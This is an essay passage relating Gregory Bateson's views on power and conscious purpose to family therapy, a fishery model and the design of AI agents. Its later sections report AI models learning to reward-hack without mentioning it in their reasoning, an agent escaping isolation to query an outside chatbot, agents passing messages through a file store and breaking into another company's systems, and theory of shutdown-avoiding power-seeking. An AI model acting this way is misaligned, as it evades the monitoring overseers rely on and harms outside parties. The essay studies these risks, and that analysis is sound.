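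In 1989, Paul Dell tried to reconcile Bateson's denial of power with therapists' talk of it. In Palmer's summary, Dell assigned the denial to scientific explanation and the talk to experience and description, so that each could be right in its own domain. Palmer rejects this division because Bateson's whole approach opposed splitting things into parts. A plainer difficulty is that a woman who says her husband decides whether she may leave the house is describing her experience but also stating a fact that a neighbour could check.

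Palmer's own answer begins with a fictional case of domestic abuse and extends to the ways people use violence to control others within and between nations. He concludes that the problem is a habit of thought that sets self against other, and that abuse and inequality would disappear if everybody abandoned it. He offers no evidence for this prediction. He also concedes that the position of Flaskas and Humphreys remains reasonable while the habit lasts, so in practice he allows today's therapists to talk about power.

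Even if causation is circular, responsibility doesn't have to be shared. A woman's withdrawal may be among the causes of a man's next blow, but he still chose to strike her. Bateson could have distinguished causing violence from being responsible for it while still denying one-sided control, but he didn't. Therapists who learned from him to distrust blame had little help in deciding when somebody deserved it.

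### Who adapts more

Guddemi found it ironic to build a theory of power on the work of Bateson, who was so sceptical of the concept. He tried to explain how people can influence each other and still have unequal power. *You Are Adapting More to Me Than I Am Adapting to You* starts from the point that people form part of each other's environments, so each must adapt to the other, though not necessarily equally. If a change in their relationship forces A to make greater compensating changes than B in order to keep going, then B has more power in the relationship.

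Guddemi's example is an employment contract. The employee may depend on the job for her survival, while the employer usually has much less at stake in any one appointment, so she changes her life to fit the organisation far more than it changes to fit her. The employer still doesn't cause her actions in detail, so this isn't full control. Guddemi adds that Goebbels's need for reports didn't make the dictatorship any less unjust.

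This approach works well for domestic violence. The woman may give up friends, money and freedom of movement to stay safe, while the man gives up very little. A therapist can describe how each responds to the other and still see who loses more. Guddemi also points out that a dominant party who narrows the other's choices may lose whatever the other would have discovered independently. This makes Bateson's warning concrete, since a boss who allows only approved answers stops hearing about problems he hasn't thought of.

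Guddemi admits that it is unclear how to measure which side adapts "more". A newborn baby's parents, for example, rearrange their sleep, work and home around it, and it adapts little to them. If the side that adapts less has the power, the baby has it. But the baby depends on its parents for survival, and they don't depend on it for theirs. Guddemi's account needs to compare what each side has at stake, and the slogan in his title describes how much each side adapts.

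### Having power and believing in it

Psychologists have studied the effects of power mostly by making people feel powerful. In *Illusory Control*, Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2009) asked some participants to recall a time when they had power over somebody, others to recall a time when somebody had power over them, and a third group to recall something neutral. The researchers then offered a reward for predicting the roll of a die and let participants choose whether to roll it themselves or have the experimenter roll it, though this choice makes no difference to the odds. Everyone who had recalled holding power chose to roll, compared with fewer than seven in ten in each of the other groups.

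The groups were small, and the method has produced mixed results. When Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a related experiment at many sites for *Many Labs 3* (2016), recalling power had no reliable effect on how well people took another person's point of view.

If the die result holds, it reverses the order Bateson proposed. He thought a false belief in control comes first and corrupts those who hold it, but in this experiment a reminder of having power produced the false belief. That would partly support the saying he called nonsense, since power would corrupt by teaching people the error he described. But the participants only rolled a die, and nobody behaved badly. To test Bateson's claim, researchers would have to measure how strongly people believe in one-sided control, give authority to some of them at random, and watch how all of them treat others. If the idea alone corrupts,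 the believers should behave worse even without authority.

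## What the argument means for building purposive agents

A purposive agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses its actions to bring about a goal. Bateson wrote about all three and argued that in each, conscious purpose misses how results feed back on the planner. In his 1968 conference paper, he said that a view of the world shaped by conscious purpose discloses "only arcs of circuits", cut off from the rest by selective attention.

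### Mr Smith and the computer

Bateson gave the example of a Mr Smith, whose colleagues expect him to think only of the company's purposes when he enters its board room. Mercifully, Bateson added, Mr Smith can't do this completely, so some decisions still come from wider and wiser parts of his mind. Bateson called companies, parties, unions and nations "self-maximizing entities". The law treats them somewhat like persons, but he thought them "aggregates of parts of persons", since each member sets aside most of himself when acting for them.

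In his 1966 lecture, Bateson described governments that used game theory and computers to choose their foreign policy. Their analysts worked out what seemed to be the rules of the international game, entered each side's weapons and grievances, and computed the move least likely to lose. Bateson objected that anyone who follows such advice affirms the rules that went into the machine. If the other side does the same, the rules become more rigid, and he thought the rules themselves needed to change. He also noticed that people who obey a computer feel a little less responsible for the result. He named no government or decision, so the passage describes a danger without showing that it had occurred.

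Bateson said in 1969 that a computer does not think. He held that the thinking belongs to the person, the computer and their surroundings together, because the trial and error runs through all three. Elsewhere he called the computer an arc of that larger circuit. He made an exception for a computer that regulates its own temperature, which he said does some simple thinking within itself.

That exception now covers many systems. A coding agent, for example, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times before anybody looks. By Bateson's test this loop is already a small mind, even though it includes no person. He assumed that people would be part of the circuit, but designers now have to decide where to include them.

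Bateson never turned his argument into rules for building machines. Two rules seem to follow from it, though both are inferences. Designers should prefer to give an agent several goals it can satisfy rather than one quantity to maximise. They should also count themselves, and the instruments they use to watch the agent, as parts of the system they are designing.

### Eighty fish or a hundred and ten

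Bateson comes closest to stating the rule about maximising in his 1970 essay for the New York planners. He says that a civilisation can reach a dead end by adopting courses that bring a short-term advantage and then becoming locked into them. He thinks this is more certain to be lethal when people choose those courses to maximise single variables. He gives no worked example, but a fishery can serve as one.

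Suppose a lake can hold 1,000 fish, and a stock of *S* fish grows by 0.4*S*(1 − *S*/1000) each season. The stock can't grow when the lake is full or when there are no fish to breed, so growth peaks in between, at 100 fish a season from a stock of 500. The owner starts with a full lake and catches the same number of fish every season.

| Season | Stock with a catch of 80 | Stock with a catch of 110 |
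|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 746 | 599 |
| 20 | 727 | 487 |
| 30 | 724 | 367 |
| 39 | 724 | 69 |

With a catch of 80, the stock settles near 724, where growth exactly replaces the catch. A catch of 110 is more than the stock can ever grow in a season, so the stock falls every season. The decline is slow for a long time, at about ten fish a season around season 20, and an owner who looked only at the catch would see 110 fish every season for 39 seasons. In season 40, only 94 fish are left.

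Growth also matches a catch of 80 at a stock of about 276, but that balance is unstable. A stock that has settled at 724 can lose more than 400 fish to disease and recover, but if it drops below 276, the same catch will eventually reduce it to zero. In his paper on Bateson's conscious-purpose argument, Guddemi connects Bateson with the ecologist C. S. Holling, who studied ecosystems that have several stable states and can move abruptly between them. Guddemi thinks Bateson anticipated much of Holling's work.

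An economist would answer that the greedy owner was bad at maximising. After the collapse his total catch is 4,384 fish, which an owner who takes 80 a season passes in the fifty-fifth season. An owner who wants the largest total over a century should therefore spare the stock. If the owner discounts future catches at a rate *i* per season, and fishing costs nothing, the most profitable stock to keep, *S*, satisfies 0.4(1 − *S*/500) = *i*. That gives 500 fish for an owner who doesn't discount at all and 375 at a rate of 10 per cent. At 40 per cent or more it pays to empty the lake. The mathematician Colin Clark published the general result in 1973. On this account the fault lies in the owner's objective, since a maximiser who values future catches enough will conserve the stock.

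The reply is correct, but it assumes that the owner knows the growth rate. An owner who keeps 500 fish and takes exactly 100 every season has no margin, because after any loss growth falls below 100 and the stock declines to nothing. He can save it by counting the fish and using the count to set the catch, so that he takes fewer after a bad season. A maximiser who understood his own uncertainty would do the same. The case for a modest goal is that it leaves room for error when the owner doesn't understand his uncertainty.

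### Goals an agent can satisfy

A limited goal doesn't necessarily limit what an agent does to reach it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be perfectly certain that it had made them. It might keep counting and checking forever, and acquire more and more resources to do so. Although the number of paperclips is fixed, the machine is still maximising its probability of success, which can always rise a little.

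Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gets around this by limiting the search. Her agent ranks the actions that some trusted source, such as an ordinary worker, might take, and picks at random from the best fraction *q* of them. Its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from copying the worker. With *q* = 0.1, a disaster that the worker would cause once in a million tries has at most a one in 100,000 chance of happening. The guarantee depends on how safe the worker is, and it weakens over a long series of choices.

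Telling a language model to keep something within limits may not be enough either. In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose gave models long simulated tasks that required holding quantities near a target, as a body holds its temperature. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began increasing a single quantity without limit, and they seldom recovered. A short test would have missed the problem. Newer models have since replaced those in the experiment, so the failure rates are out of date.

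Bateson's ecology also poses a problem for designers who give an agent modest goals. In his oak wood, the species stay in balance only because each would keep growing if the others didn't restrain it, and a species that can't increase its numbers dies out. An easily satisfied agent released among maximisers may disappear in the same way. His account therefore supports limits on the whole population of agents at least as strongly as it supports modest goals for each one.

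### Penalising the warning signal

Bateson's 1968 paper also gives practical advice about warnings. The body breathes harder in response to excess carbon dioxide, which is fairly harmless and arrives earlier than a lack of oxygen. He thought that all biological controls need such harmless triggers, and mentioned a diver who learns to ignore the signal and runs into serious danger.

Developers of language models have such a signal in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They read it to see whether a model is solving the task or taking a shortcut that only earns a good score, which they call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that applied training pressure to this written reasoning. According to the report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026),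 words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on the vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved when it was getting worse.

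In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning is the likely cause. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, when a model they penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

Bateson's argument helps to explain this case, though applying it here is an inference. The developers were reading the model's reasoning to learn about the model, but training changed the model in a way that made its reasoning an unreliable guide. Similarly, a diver who breathes fast before going under gets rid of carbon dioxide without gaining much oxygen, and so loses the urge to come up. Powers's control theory explains the case equally well. A control system regulates what it senses, so a penalty based on the model's words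 controlled those words. Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target. Bateson adds a reason to look for the problem before it happens, by asking whether the agent's training can affect each instrument used to observe it.

### Thirty-five seconds

Some narrow control over AI systems works well. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a wider defence that combines such measures with isolation, monitoring and training models to behave as intended.

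The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the halt is hard to evade because it acts on the infrastructure that runs the models. It therefore works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a particular program. The remaining 35-second delay comes from stored copies of earlier permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

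This is control of a single variable, whether output continues, and Bateson's argument about circuits doesn't show that it is an illusion. But somebody has to give the order, and the order depends on information. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI had announced Control Room, an agent on a search task found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to examine it three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. A faster switch shortens the time it takes to carry out the order, but it doesn't shorten the time before the alarm and does little to shorten the time people spend deciding.

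The switch therefore shares a weakness with the Google run. If training has taught a model to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning may raise no alarm, and then nobody will use the 35-second stop. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release, which suggests it recognizes that the switch depends on monitoring.

An earlier incident came without a harmless warning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages by leaving files in an internal software store. They also used the store to reach the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The store became unstable and went down on 4 July, and the security response began the next day. The agents had formed a circuit that included no person, and the damage seems to have raised the alarm. OpenAI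 now has its strongest models try to break out of their isolation so that its staff can find such gaps first.

### Power as a number

Bateson denied that the various things people call power add up to one quantity. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined such a quantity in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), a mathematical paper about agents that choose the best possible actions in a known environment. For an agent in state *s*, they write

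POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is a goal, expressed as a reward for each state, and E is the average over goals drawn from a chosen distribution. *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect under that goal from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent gets the reward of its present state whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

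An agent in a hallway with three rooms must enter one and stay there. Each goal gives every room an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The agent picks the room with the highest reward, which averages 0.75 across goals, so the hallway's power is 0.75. A hallway with one room has a power of 0.5. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open. Switching an agent off usually leaves it few options, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for many goals.

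The calculation treats the building as fixed. Suppose a guard can tell which room the agent wants and locks it. The agent now gets its second choice, which averages 1/2, so the extra rooms give it no advantage over the hallway with one unguarded room. The definition can't include this guard because it uses the same environment for every goal, and his behavior depends on the goal. It could include a guard who always locked the same door, since his habit could be part of the description of the building. To include the guard who responds to the goal, we would have to compute the best the agent can do given how others will respond to each plan. We could still assign power a value, but it would depend on the agent's relationship with the others as well as on its position.

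Bateson used Prohibition in the United States as an example of an environment that responds to attempts to control it. After alcohol was banned, he wrote, society kept up the supply by producing a new profession, the bootlegger, and the police then changed in order to control the bootleggers. When repeal came up, one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to favour keeping the ban. The legislators changed many lives, but anyone who had estimated their power from the drinking habits of 1919 would have overestimated it.

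Turner's formula for power also roughly measures the flexibility that Bateson wanted planners to protect, though from the point of view of one agent. Bateson objected to people accumulating it as if more were always better, but he worried a good deal about a society running out of it.

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham bring the two concerns together in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They propose an AI system that aims to increase people's ability to pursue a wide range of goals, with more weight on people who have little of it. "Soft" means that the system doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. Bateson would probably have distrusted any single score for human power, especially one that a machine computes. But a system that protected people's spare options would be doing what he wanted planners to do.

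### Replacing Mr Smith

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power even if no machine seeks it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, the institutions can keep running while depending less on people, who will find it harder to correct them. Competition pushes each firm or state to hand over these roles, and when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in others.

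The comparison with Bateson is again an inference, but his board room example fits the argument well. He took some comfort from the inability of Mr Smith, a board member, to serve only the company. Smith has children, goes fishing and may dislike what the factory does to the river, and some of this affects his vote. If the company replaces him with an agent that attends only to its stated purpose, it loses a correction that nobody designed and that isn't in his job description.

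Smith's wider mind also includes vanity and a wish for a larger office, so replacing him with an artificial director may remove some bad influences along with the good ones. An artificial director need not be narrow, either. Its developers could train it to refuse a profitable plan that would poison the river, and it might refuse more reliably than Smith, who needs his salary to pay his mortgage. But someone would have to anticipate the danger to the river, or give the agent values broad enough to cover it, and the company would have to keep using an agent that sometimes voted against profitable plans.
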